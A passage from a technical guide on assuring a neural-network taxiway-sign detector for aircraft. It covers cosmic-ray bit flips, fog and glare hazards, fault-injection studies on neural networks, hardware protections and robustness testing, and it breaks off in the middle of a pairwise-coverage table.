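The Sun's role is doubtful. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space weather centre SIDC, notes that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray more plausible. It says Airbus settled on radiation as the explanation after ruling out every other scenario on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. Direct proof is unlikely, since a passing neutron leaves no trace. The article also describes the violent pitch-down of a Qantas A330 in 2008. Australian investigators considered a single event upset extremely unlikely in that case and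 attributed the pitch-down to false data from one sensor unit and a limitation in the software that processed the data.

The authorities have confirmed little since. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive and allowed other approved computers besides those with L103+. EASA still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation. The NTSB likewise lists a concern with the ELAC software design as a possible factor. The investigation was still open in August 2026.

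The ELACs run conventional software, so the case is evidence about the hazard, not about how learned models behave. It shows how widely a weakness can spread through a shared software version. If the BEA is right about the switchover, the case is also a reason to analyse the handover between two channels as carefully as the channels themselves.

The sign detector works on the ground, where radiation is much weaker. The number of neutrons peaks at about 60,000 feet and is two or three orders of magnitude lower at sea level (Hands, 2017, *Aviation Exposure to Solar Energetic Particle Events*). But if the detector stays on during cruise, its memory can collect errors that are still there when the aircraft taxis in.

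SIDC reports that during a solar storm on 11 November 2025, after the JetBlue incident, radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level and memory errors could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a network with 25 million one-byte parameters, which takes up 0.025 gigabytes, would collect 1.5 errors an hour, and a single error could change its answers. Separate particles would hit the two channels, but the storm raises the error rate of both. If each channel is ten times as likely as usual to have an error in a given hour, both are a hundred times as likely to have one in the same hour, provided the probabilities are small.

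Established protections include parity bits, error-correcting codes and storing critical data three times, according to a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* who draws on existing guidance. Airbus told the BBC, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, that its remedy refreshes the corrupted value so quickly that it cannot affect the controls. A network that loads its parameters only once, at start-up, has no such refresh, so the sign detector should reload its parameters from protected storage after landing and verify the copy before taxiing.

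Choosing how severe an event to assume is harder for radiation than for lightning, which has standard test pulses. Keith Ryden says in the University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* that aviation has no consistent way to assess extreme space weather. His team has proposed a scale with thresholds for monitoring, rerouting and grounding flights.

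### Weather that leaves the equipment healthy

Low sun and fog belong on the list of particular risks for a learned component, because they can push the input of every camera outside the operational design domain while all the equipment passes its self-tests. They are not on the customary list because they cause no damage.

An engineer can use astronomy to estimate how often the sun is low. At a latitude of 50° around the equinox, the sun takes about an hour to climb from the horizon to 10° and as long to sink back in the evening, so it is this low for 8.7% of the 24-hour day. If glare is a problem when the aircraft points within 20° of the sun on either side, 11% of headings are affected. Multiplying the two percentages gives a glare problem during about 1% of taxiing, before any allowance for cloud.

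This assumes that traffic is spread evenly over the day and over all headings. At an airport with east–west taxiways and many early departures, the share could easily be 3%. To stay within the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ on failures from glare, the detector could then fail in only 0.5% of low-sun encounters instead of 1.5%, and the test would need about 600 such encounters without a failure instead of 200. Low sun dazzles the pilot too, but a pilot can lower a visor or look from a different angle.

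Snow can cover the sign and hide it from the crew and every camera, so separating the cameras does not help. Snow also requires de-icing, and fluid that runs over the camera windows leaves a film on both. One common type of fluid contains a green dye, which would darken the red of a no-entry sign. Dirty camera windows and covered signs are therefore likely on the same days, so an analyst should not multiply their probabilities.

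### Fog: one entry from event to requirement

*Event.* The aircraft taxis in fog. Meteorologists describe fog by the visibility V, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. The difference in brightness between the red and white parts of a sign at distance d falls to a fraction

e^(−3d/V)

of its value in clear air. At 85 metres, 28% remains if the visibility is 200 metres, and 8% if it is 100 metres.

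Fog affects both cameras, wherever they are mounted, as well as both pilots and the tower controller who might otherwise notice the wrong turn. The processors, warning system and position receiver work normally, and nothing reports a fault.

*Effect.* The detector misses the sign just when the pilot, its backup, is most likely to miss it too. Suppose that in clear air the pilot misses one sign in 1,000 and the detector one in 20,000, but in dense fog the pilot misses one in ten and the detector one in two. Suppose also that 0.5% of encounters occur in dense fog (all invented figures). Averaged over all weather, the pilot misses 0.15% of signs and the detector 0.25%, and the product is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability that both miss a sign is

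0.995 × 0.001 × 0.00005 + 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴,

about 66 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the fog. The detector's misses in fog also exceed its own budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ by a factor of more than 12.

*Derivation of a limit.* Suppose tests show that the network meets its required miss rate as long as at least half of the brightness difference remains. It can then work out to a distance of 0.23 × V. At a speed of v metres per second, the system needs 1.2 seconds to collect its images, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and braking takes v²/12 metres, so the sign must be recognisable from

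4.2v + v²/12

metres away. Setting the two distances equal gives the highest speed at which the alert still comes in time:

| Visibility | Distance at which half the difference remains | Highest taxi speed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 17 m | 7 knots |
| 100 m | 23 m | 9 knots |
| 200 m | 46 m | 18 knots |
| 300 m | 69 m | 25 knots |
| 370 m or more | 85 m | 30 knots |

The formula assumes uniform fog in daylight. At night, light from the aircraft's lamps scatters back into the camera, so the limits need to be checked then too.

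*Resulting requirements.*

1. The operational design domain shall state the lowest permitted visibility for each taxi speed.
2. Outside these limits, the system shall tell the crew that it is unavailable. It shall determine this from measured visibility and not from the network's confidence, which can stay high when the sign is invisible.
3. The fault tree shall have a separate branch for fog, with probabilities for the pilot and the detector that apply in fog.
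4. If the crew needs the alert in denser fog, a channel that does not depend on sight, such as one based on the airport map, shall provide it.

The fourth requirement matters because switching the detector off in fog improves its failure statistics without making the aircraft safer. With the figures above, the pilot alone would miss one sign in ten in dense fog. Even a detector that works half the time would reduce this to one in 20, if the crew stays as alert as before.

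## Injecting hardware faults into the model and its processor

A hardware fault, unlike fog, can make the detector miss a sign in a clear image, for example when a particle changes a stored parameter or the processor skips a step. A self-test will find a dead processor but may miss one wrong bit among the 200 million that hold a network's parameters. Engineers can't tell from the network's design which of those bits affect the result, so they flip bits on purpose and count how often the result changes.

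### Planning the experiment

The engineer has to settle five things before the first injection:

1. Fault type. A transient fault changes a value once, as a particle does, and the next write to the same place removes it. A permanent fault, such as a worn-out transistor, holds a bit at 0 or at 1 for good. The engineer also decides whether to change one bit at a time or several, since one particle can upset neighbouring memory cells.
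2. Location. The fault can hit the weights (the parameters that multiply the inputs), the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, or the control logic, which contains the counters that decide what the processor calculates next.
3. Level. The engineer can change a number in the software, flip a bit in a simulation of the circuit, or put the real chip in a particle beam.
4. Workload. This is the network and the images it processes during the test.
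5. Dangerous outcome. The engineer has to define which changes in the result count.

*Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic fault injection loop. A program runs the network without faults on a set of images and stores the results as a reference. It then changes one bit, runs the same images, compares the results with the reference, restores the bit and moves on to the next fault.

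In the sign detector, the effect of a fault depends largely on where it occurs. A wrong intermediate value usually disappears after one image, and post-processing still confirms a sign even if the detector misses it in six of 12 images. A wrong weight stays in memory and is used for every later image until the system reloads it, so all 12 results can be wrong.

Ruospo and colleagues injected permanent faults into weights. Their fault list has two entries for each bit, one with the bit stuck at 0 and one with it stuck at 1. One of the two always matches the stored value, so half of the list cannot change anything in a frozen network. An engineer has to double the study's percentages before comparing them with those from bit flips.

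They count a fault as unsafe if it changes the network's top answer or shifts its confidence by more than 5%. This definition is useful for comparing the layers of a network, but a safety assessment needs one based on the behavior of the whole component. For the sign detector, a fault is dangerous if it causes the component to leave unconfirmed a sign that it would otherwise confirm, confirm a sign that is not there, or stop sending results without reporting a fault.

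### What each level of injection misses

| Level | What the engineer does | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Changes a number while the network's program runs | Control logic, registers inside the processor, faults that corrupt many values at once |
| Circuit simulation | Flips a bit in a register or on a wire of a simulated chip | The real upset rate; large networks and long image sequences, because it is slow |
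| Particle beam | Exposes the working chip to neutrons or protons | Which bit the particle hit and how the error spread |

Software injection is fast, needs no knowledge of the chip and can start early in development. But Ruospo and colleagues concede that it is not very accurate and that the same fault can have different effects in different machine learning libraries. An intermediate option is to inject the faults in software that runs on the real processor.

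Circuit simulation requires the chip's design, which makers of commercial processors rarely release. It is also slow. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger for Belle II* that testing each of their circuit's 211,245 signals in a separate run would take about 488 days, even with many runs in parallel.

A beam test uses real particles and the real chip, so it includes faults that nobody thought to simulate, such as one particle upsetting several bits. But Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline* that only a few of a chip's internal signals can be observed from outside. A test team may learn that the network gave 40 wrong answers without learning which registers to protect.

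An applicant will usually need to inject faults at more than one level. A beam test can measure the upset rate per bit, a simulation can identify the sensitive registers, and software injection can show how wrong weights affect the model's output over thousands of images.

### Why the position of the bit matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

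(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F / 2²³),

where s is the sign bit, E the exponent and F the fraction, both read as whole numbers. For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight bits gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In a sum of a few thousand ordinary products, this one term decides the result.

The largest possible error is smaller for an 8-bit whole number. It ranges from −128 to 127, so one bit flip can change it by at most 128 steps.

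| Stored number | Format | Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.5 | 32-bit floating point | Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 32-bit floating point | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 32-bit floating point | Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 32-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 2.0 | 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 0 |
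| 0.5 | 8-bit integer, step 1/128 | Top bit | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 8-bit integer, step 1/128 | Lowest bit | 0.508 |

Ruospo and colleagues tested networks with 32-bit floating-point weights and found that every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. Faults in the sign and fraction bits had little or no effect. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in fixed-point formats, flips in the sign bit and the high-order bits generally do the most damage. The findings are compatible because an 8-bit integer has no exponent and its top bit is also its sign.

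In the 8-bit format, the error from a bit flip still depends on the step size. With weights between −1 and 1, the worst error from one flip is about 1. If a single outlier widens the range to between −20 and 20, one flip can change a weight by 20, which is larger than almost any correct weight in the network.

### How many faults to inject

A network with 25 million one-byte weights has 200 million bits in which a fault could occur, and the engineer would have to test each one on many images. Engineers inject a random sample instead. If a share p of all possible faults is dangerous, the share measured in n random injections has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of such measurements fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true share. Setting this distance equal to the acceptable margin e and solving for n gives

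n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

Nobody knows p in advance, so engineers use 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of one percentage point, e is 0.01 and

n = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 9,604.

If the total number of possible faults N is small, fewer injections are enough:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (1.96² × p(1 − p))).

Ruospo and colleagues applied this formula to each layer of a small object detector. A layer with 302 million possible faults needed 9,604 injections, and one with 27,648 needed 7,128. All 12 layers together needed about 112,000 injections, which take about 44 hours at seven images per fault and 0.2 seconds per image.

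A margin of one percentage point is enough to tell whether 5% or 15% of faults are dangerous, but it is too coarse when dangerous faults are rare. If one fault in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 9,604 has a 91% chance of containing none. Finding none in the sample shows only that, with 95% confidence, the dangerous share is below 0.031%, which still allows up to 62,000 dangerous bits out of 200 million. Measuring a share of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value would take about 38 million injections.

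The formula also does not account for the choice of images. Seven images are very few, and faults in the first layer were unsafe noticeably more often in one of them, a crowded scene with several horses, than in the others. For the sign detector, the workload should include distant, dirty and half-covered signs, because a small error is more likely to change a result already close to the threshold. Ruospo and colleagues also warn that retraining can change the outcome, so a developer who updates the weights has to repeat the campaign.

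### Choosing faults by the value they change

Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into an enormous number but turns 2.0 into zero. A random sample ignores this difference and wastes many injections on flips with a predictable effect. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduce the waste by grouping the stored values. For each layer and each bit position, their method has five steps:

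1. Run the network without faults and record how often each intermediate value occurs. For weights, read the values directly from the model.
2. Calculate how far the flip would move each value, without running the network again. A regression tree, a simple model that splits a range wherever the outcome changes sharply, then divides the values into intervals in which the flip has a similar effect.
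3. Give each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, which rises with the size of the change.
4. Distribute the injections in proportion to W × √(r(1 − r)), where W is the share of values that fall in the interval.
5. Measure how often the network's answer changes in each interval, multiply each result by W, and add them up.

The square root is largest when r is 0.5, so most injections go to common values where the outcome is hard to predict. Few go to flips that will almost certainly do nothing or almost certainly change the answer.

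To check TreeFI, Bires and colleagues first injected every possible fault into the intermediate values of a small image classifier, using 5,000 images. TreeFI's estimates stayed within the target of one percentage point, and it identified the same vulnerable layers and bits. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, whereas an established sampling method needed 740,354 and more than seven hours. Across five networks, TreeFI used on average 45 times fewer injections for faults in intermediate values. For weights, which vary less, it used 6 to 18 times fewer.

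The saving does not by itself solve the problem of rare faults, because TreeFI aims for the same margin of error as the older methods. If an engineer used a 21-fold saving to enlarge the sample, the margin would shrink by a factor of about √21, from one percentage point to roughly 0.2. The risk score depends only on how far a value moves, so TreeFI may put too few injections where a network is unusually sensitive to small changes. Of 88 settings tested for the score, 28 missed the target, mostly those that concentrated the injections too sharply. The experiments so far cover only single bit flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers. Bires and colleagues expect the method to work for 8-bit integers but have not tested it on them.

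### Faults inside the processor

A processor running a network converted to 8-bit numbers still uses some wider numbers. Many AI processors contain a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply an input by a weight, add the product to a running total and pass the total on. The inputs and weights have 8 bits, but the total needs 32 to avoid overflow.

Jonckers and colleagues simulated such a processor, flipped single bits in its registers at random moments, and compared each classification with the fault-free one. Faults in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the answer. Faults in the 32-bit accumulators, where the totals build up, changed it much more often:

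| Network and images | Accuracy without faults | Highest share of accumulator faults that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, handwritten digits | 96.9% | About 25% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 98.6% | About 2.5% |
| Convolutional network, small colour photographs | 70.8% | About 30% |

The accumulators are vulnerable because a flip can change the total greatly and each total stays in its register for a long time. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the difference between the second and third rows to the lower accuracy of the third network, which has less margin for numerical errors. If they are right, faults in the sign detector's processor would do more harm in poor visibility, when the network is already close to missing the sign.

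A simulation can go one level deeper, to the individual logic gates, as *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) does for an accelerator intended for satellites. In the accelerator's protected mode, the two halves of the calculating array perform the same calculation one clock cycle apart, so that a brief disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. The accelerator compares the results before writing them to memory and repeats the calculation if they differ.

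For each scenario, the simulation injected 100,000 faults, one per run, at random places and times. Some flipped a stored bit, and others disturbed a logic signal for a single clock cycle. In the unprotected version, between 6.5% and 7.6% of faults led to a wrong result in memory. In the protected version, about 0.20% to 0.25% did, and the chip corrected every error it detected. With this many injections, the margin of error at 0.2% is about 0.03 percentage points, which is small enough to measure the improvement.

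A wrong result here means any wrong number in the output of a single layer. Many such errors would not change the network's final answer, so the 7% is not the share of faults that would make a detector miss a sign.

Tedeschi and colleagues also injected 100,000 faults into the unprotected controller alone. The visible failures were mostly wrong results, with few hangs. For example, a flipped bit in a counter can end a loop early, so the chip skips part of the calculation but still delivers a result on time. A timer that checks whether results arrive would not detect this error.

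Other circuits fail mainly by stopping. Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested a neural network that runs on a programmable chip and selects which collisions to record in a particle physics experiment. They injected 1,442,840 upsets and looked for stalled stages, runs that never finished, and output packets that the next system could not read. When they targeted the whole design, almost every run failed, because they injected an upset every 1.8 microseconds, far more often than radiation would cause one. Their results can therefore be used to compare parts of the design, but not to predict how often it will fail in use.

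Their experiment also shows that where failures are observed can distort a measurement. For faults in the pre-processing stage, the mean time to failure was 142 microseconds when they monitored only the chip's output and 30 microseconds when they also monitored the connections between stages. A stage could stall long before the failure appeared at the output. This delay hardly affects a failure rate when real faults are hours apart, but it matters in an accelerated test and whenever another part has to react quickly. The sign detector has about 1.2 seconds to collect its images, so a timer on each stage could save part of that time.

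### Measuring what the vehicle does

A changed output is harmless if the rest of the system corrects it, and a nearly correct output can still cause an accident. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues therefore connected two driving systems to a road simulator and recorded what the car did (*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*). The first, Learning by Cheating (LBC), is a research system that drives without human help. The second, OpenPilot, assists the driver in more than 250 car models and returns control to the driver when its safety checks find a problem.

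Each run used a network with two flipped bits in one 32-bit weight. Schmedding and colleagues chose two flips because common error-correcting memory can detect them but not repair them. They selected the weights in three ways: 1,000 faults at random, the 500 most important weights, and the 50 most important. To rank the weights, they used

importance = (g × w)²,

where w is the weight and g measures how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in it.

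| System and outcome | No fault | Random weights | 500 most important | 50 most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC: accident | 0% | 5.9% | 12% | 14% |
| OpenPilot: car crosses a lane line | 10% | 23.4% | 29.6% | 62.5% |
| OpenPilot: hazard (too close to the car ahead, or well out of lane) | 0% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| OpenPilot: accident | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

In LBC, the hazards appeared between one and two seconds into the run, and all of them ended in accidents. In one run, the network got four of the five points on the car's path right, but the fifth was wrong, and the car turned too wide and hit a wall. The average accuracy of the five points would still have looked fairly good.

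OpenPilot had far fewer accidents than hazards because it handed control back to the driver in about a fifth of the runs. But its most common alert, raised when the planner could not calculate a path, appeared in 19.8% of runs with random faults and only 4.0% of runs with faults in the 50 most important weights. The most harmful faults tended to produce paths that looked feasible. The 0.1% accident rate with random faults comes from one accident in 1,000 runs, so the true rate could be nearly five times as high.

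To calculate a failure rate, the engineer needs to know what share of all faults is dangerous, and only a random sample of faults can estimate that. Targeted injection is useful for finding bad cases to test the safeguards, but using its 14% in the failure rate would wrongly assume that the 50 targeted weights are typical of all 21 million.

The 5.9% for LBC may arise because nearly every flip of a weight's top exponent bit caused an accident and few other flips did, though Schmedding and colleagues do not discuss this explanation. Most weights are smaller than 2, and flipping the top exponent bit of such a weight produces an enormous number. If the program picks two of a weight's 32 bits at random, it picks that bit in 6.25% of cases. With single flips, it would do so in one case in 32, or about 3%.

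### From the dangerous share to a failure rate

The rate of dangerous upsets is

bits exposed × upsets per bit-hour × dangerous share.

The second factor depends on the radiation and the chip. As Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain, it equals the particle flux multiplied by the cross-section, the effective area in which a particle causes an upset. Avionics engineers commonly assume a flux of 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at 40,000 feet and a latitude of 45°, counting only neutrons above 10 million electronvolts. Standard 62396-1 of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers cross-sections per bit for common types of memory and how to measure them in proton and neutron beams.

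The space weather centre SIDC's estimate of 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte was for a storm with nearly ten times the normal radiation, so the normal figure would be about 6. A gigabyte has 8 × 10⁹ bits, which gives 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets per bit-hour. At the usual flux, this corresponds to a cross-section of 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ square centimetres per bit:

6,000 × 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ = 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The applicant should replace this value with a measurement of the actual chip, because chips differ widely. Tedeschi and colleagues cite 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ upsets per bit per day for one memory, made with a radiation-resistant process, in geostationary orbit in quiet conditions. That is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit per hour, a quarter of the figure for the airliner, even though the satellite has no atmosphere to shield it.

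With 200 million bits of weights, the sign detector would have 0.15 upsets per hour at cruising altitude. If 1% of them were dangerous (an invented figure), the rate of dangerous upsets would be 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, which exceeds the objective of 10⁻³ for the whole function. Storing the same weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers would increase the rate, because they would take up four times as many bits. If one flip in 32 were dangerous, the rate of dangerous upsets would be 0.019 per hour, about 12 times as high.

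The processor's registers add much less. If the accelerator had 100,000 register bits with the same upset rate, and 7% of upsets gave a wrong result, the registers would cause 5 × 10⁻⁶ wrong results per hour.

How long a wrong weight stays in memory can matter more than the upset rate. If the detector loads its weights once, before departure, they will have suffered 0.6 upsets on average after four hours of cruise. The probability of a dangerous upset is then about 0.6%, or 30 times the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for failing to confirm a sign. If the detector reloads its weights after landing, only upsets during taxiing count. Assuming ten minutes of taxiing and a hundredth of the upset rate at cruising altitude, the average is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ upsets, and the probability of a dangerous one is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

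Reloading also reduces the number of injections needed. Suppose the engineer reserves a tenth of the budget, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for wrong weights. Without reloading, at most one upset in 30,000 may be dangerous, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 injections with no dangerous result. With reloading, up to 8% of upsets may be dangerous, and 36 such injections are enough. A larger campaign would still be worth running to find the worst faults.

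A function that operates throughout the flight has to reload its weights while in use. If it reloads them every T hours, a wrong weight stays in memory for T/2 hours on average, so the probability that one is present at a given moment is the hourly rate of dangerous upsets multiplied by T/2. At the rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, this probability is 3 × 10⁻³ if the function reloads every four hours and 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ if it reloads every minute.

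Guidance on analysing single event effects is fairly recent. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau noted in a safety issue notice (ATSB, 2011) that there were no specific certification requirements for these effects and that formal design guidance had only just appeared. EASA's *Single Event Effects (SEE) Caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2018) gives a method for showing that the effects on an aircraft's systems are acceptable. EUROCAE's *Development of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis for Use in Safety Assessments* (2018), written jointly with SAE, connects the analysis to the safety assessment. A later EASA bulletin, *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021), refers readers to EASA's 2018 method and the IEC standard.

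### Choosing the protection

| Protection | Catches | Lets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One wrong bit per word (corrected); two (detected) | Some errors of three or more bits; all calculation errors | 22% more memory, plus checking circuits |
| Range limits | Extreme values | Wrong values within the normal range | Very little extra calculation |
| Checksums on matrix products | Wrong weights and wrong sums | Errors in the steps between products | One extra row or column per matrix |
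| Duplication with retry | Errors in one of the two calculations | Wrong weights or inputs that both use | About twice the calculation |
| Triplication with voting | Errors in one of the three copies | Shared inputs; faults in the voter | At least three times the circuit area |

Error-correcting memory, which stores check bits beside the data, is the most direct protection for weights. The version in Safe-NEureka adds seven check bits to every 32 bits of data. Ruospo and colleagues go too far in calling such codes ineffective because modern chips suffer multiple errors. Separate particles will rarely hit the same word. At the upset rate above, the probability that any of the network's 6.25 million words is hit twice in four hours is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The danger is that one particle flips several neighbouring bits. If 1% of upsets flipped two bits in one word, there would be 0.006 such errors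 per flight, and the memory would detect them. The system could then reload the affected weights, provided the designer had connected the memory's error signal to something that responds to it.

Range limits cut off any intermediate value outside the range seen in normal operation. Schmedding and colleagues added a published method of this kind, Ranger, to LBC. For two faults in earlier layers, it reduced accidents from 100% of runs to none. For two faults in the last layers, accidents stayed at 100% for one and fell only from 85% to 78% for the other. A limited value in those layers goes almost directly to the output, and the limit itself can be far from the correct value. The method will also help less with 8-bit numbers, where most errors are within the normal range. Because it changes values without reporting them, the designer should count the corrections. If a weight causes a correction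 in every image, it has probably changed permanently.

A checksum can detect faults in a matrix multiplication because a layer's outputs should add up to the same total as its inputs multiplied by the column sums of its weights. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by weights arranged in two rows, (2, 1) and (3, 4). The outputs are 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, which add up to 55. The columns of weights add up to 5 and 5, and 5 × 5 + 5 × 6 is also 55. If a flipped bit turns the 3 into a 7, the second output becomes 59 and the outputs add up to 75, while the stored column sums still give 55. Floating-point calculations need a tolerance for rounding, which lets small errors through. Tedeschi and colleagues describe a version that replaces the last row and column of each matrix with checksums instead of adding new ones, which keeps the calculation the same size but slightly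 reduces the network's accuracy.

Duplication and triplication protect the calculation itself. Safe-NEureka's protected mode took 70% to 90% longer than the unprotected chip and used 88% to 123% more energy, but the chip was only 15% larger because it splits an existing array in two. In a small layer, it can recalculate a corrupted block in well under a microsecond, which is negligible at ten images a second. Both halves receive the same weights, so a wrong weight in memory produces two identical wrong results, and the comparison does not detect the error. This is a common mode failure, and the chip relies on its error-correcting memory to prevent it.

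Triplicating everything takes a lot of extra circuitry, so Tedeschi and colleagues triplicated only the controller, which makes up about a tenth of the chip even after triplication. The controller is a sensible part to triplicate because one fault there can disturb every calculating unit. Triplication does not help with circuits that the designer cannot change. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an experiment on a programmable chip in which triplicating the critical modules removed only a few failures, apparently because the rest came from the vendor's logic.

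For the sign detector, error-correcting memory and a reload after landing deal with the largest contribution with little overhead. Timers on each stage catch stalls, and processing a known test image before taxiing can reveal some permanent processor faults. The engineer should then repeat the injections with all protections on and include the protective circuits among the targets, because in Safe-NEureka the remaining wrong results came from faults in the voters and the error-correction logic.

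## Testing with invalid, corrupted and out-of-domain inputs

Hardware fault injection introduces faults into the network or its processor but leaves the input images unchanged. A detector can also fail on working hardware because of the images it receives from the camera, so engineers also need to test it with degraded images. DO-178C already requires tests with abnormal inputs, but its usual method of choosing them works best when each input is a single number.

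### Why ranges and equivalence classes fail for images

DO-178C distinguishes normal-range test cases, which use inputs the software should expect, from robustness test cases, which use invalid ones. Testers cannot test every value, so they divide the inputs into equivalence classes, within which testing one value is as good as testing any other. *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020) explains that normal-range cases come from the valid classes and their boundaries, and robustness cases come from the invalid classes.

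Dividing inputs into valid and invalid classes works well for a speed. If the controller accepts taxi speeds from 0 to 30 knots, there is one valid class with an invalid class on either side, and tests at −1, 0, 15, 30 and 31 knots cover all three. A program that handles 15 knots correctly will almost certainly handle 14, because both values pass through the same lines of code.

An 8-bit pixel can have any value from 0 to 255, so a range check accepts every image, including a black image, a picture of a hangar wall and a sign buried in snow. Whether an image is valid depends on the scene, which no rule about single pixels can describe.

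Grouping images by similarity doesn't produce equivalence classes because, as Cantone points out, the relation behind such classes must be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. "Differs by at most 2" fails this condition, because it relates 3 to 5 and 5 to 7 but not 3 to 7. Similarity fails it too. In a series of images of a sign in slowly thickening fog, each image looks like the one before, yet the last shows no sign at all, and the tester cannot tell in advance where the network's answer will change.

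Cantone suggests treating two inputs as equivalent if they follow the same code path, but with a neural network this puts practically every image into one class. Testers could instead group images by which units inside the network are active, but the Airbus object classifier that Elboher and colleagues studied has about 8,000 units that can each be on or off, so there could be up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ groups. In a discussion paper on DO-178C, EUROCAE advises developers at levels A to D to derive test cases from requirements, and for a learned component the relevant requirements include the operational design domain. Testers can therefore group images by operating condition, as long as they use many images per group, since one image may not represent the rest.

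### Four groups of tests and their expected responses

Testers should define the expected response before a test starts, because almost any output can look acceptable afterwards. For a learned component, the expected response can be a correct answer, an output declared invalid, or a safe fallback. The table shows which of these responses apply to each of four groups of inputs.

| Group | Examples for the sign detector | Expected response |
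|---|---|---|
| Rare but permitted conditions | Half-covered sign; snow at dusk; wet taxiway with reflections | Correct answer, marked valid |
| Conditions outside the operational design domain | Fog below the permitted visibility; night, if the domain excludes it | Output declared invalid, and a message to the crew that the alert is unavailable |
| Corrupted signals | Frozen, missing, late, reordered or misaligned images | Correct answer if the fault is brief; otherwise an invalid output within a set time, then a safe fallback |
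| Small disturbances | Camera noise; slight changes in brightness or focus | The same correct answer as without the disturbance |

The safe fallback for the sign detector is to withdraw the alert and let the crew taxi by visual lookout, perhaps at a lower speed. If the system can also brake, the fallback must specify what happens when braking has already begun.

The detector has to output "invalid" separately from "no sign". If the controller treats both as the absence of an alert, the crew will think the detector is working when it is not. The *Runway Sign Classifier* has a validity flag for this purpose, but its comparator sets the flag to FALSE only when the two networks disagree. If both networks detect nothing in a black image, they agree, so another check is needed to mark the image as invalid. The test has to include such images.

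For each test case, the engineer records the condition and its severity, the point where the test alters the signal, the expected response, and the time allowed for that response. The test should run on the complete component with image sequences, and the engineer should record the flag and the crew message as well as the answer.

When an input is outside the operational design domain, a component that marks its output valid fails the test, even if the output is correct. The correct answer may have been luck, and nobody has established how the network performs on similar images. Inside the domain, marking an output invalid is also a failure, though a safer one than a wrong answer. If these failures were not counted, a component that marked every output invalid would pass every test, so the report should count them separately.

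### Building test categories from the data requirements

The data requirements of the *Runway Sign Classifier* provide a ready set of categories:

- Airport: San Francisco, Boston or San Diego
- Weather: fair, rain, snow or fog
- Time of day: dawn, morning, afternoon or dusk
- Distance from the sign: 10–12, 12–14 or 14–16 metres
- Camera height: 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6 or 1.6–1.9 metres
- Lateral offset from the sign's centre line: 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4 or 1.4–2 metres

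Full coverage means testing every combination, and there are

3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296.

The developers tagged 552 images with these categories, so the images cover at most 43% of the possible combinations. Only 48 of the images show snow, for which there are 324 combinations. The four published weather counts add up to 480, which suggests that 72 images have no weather tag. A reviewer can find both problems by adding up the tags, without running the network.

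It almost never snows in San Francisco or San Diego, so 216 of the 1,296 combinations rarely occur outside a simulator. The engineer can leave them out but should record the reason.

Pairwise coverage needs far fewer cases. It requires every pair of values from different factors to appear in at least one case, so fog, for example, must appear with each airport and with each distance. There are 166 such pairs. Combining four kinds of weather with four times of day takes 16 cases, and the following 16 cover all the other pairs as well. Each entry gives the airport and the lower end of the ranges for distance, height and offset, in metres.

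| | Dawn | Morning | Afternoon | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
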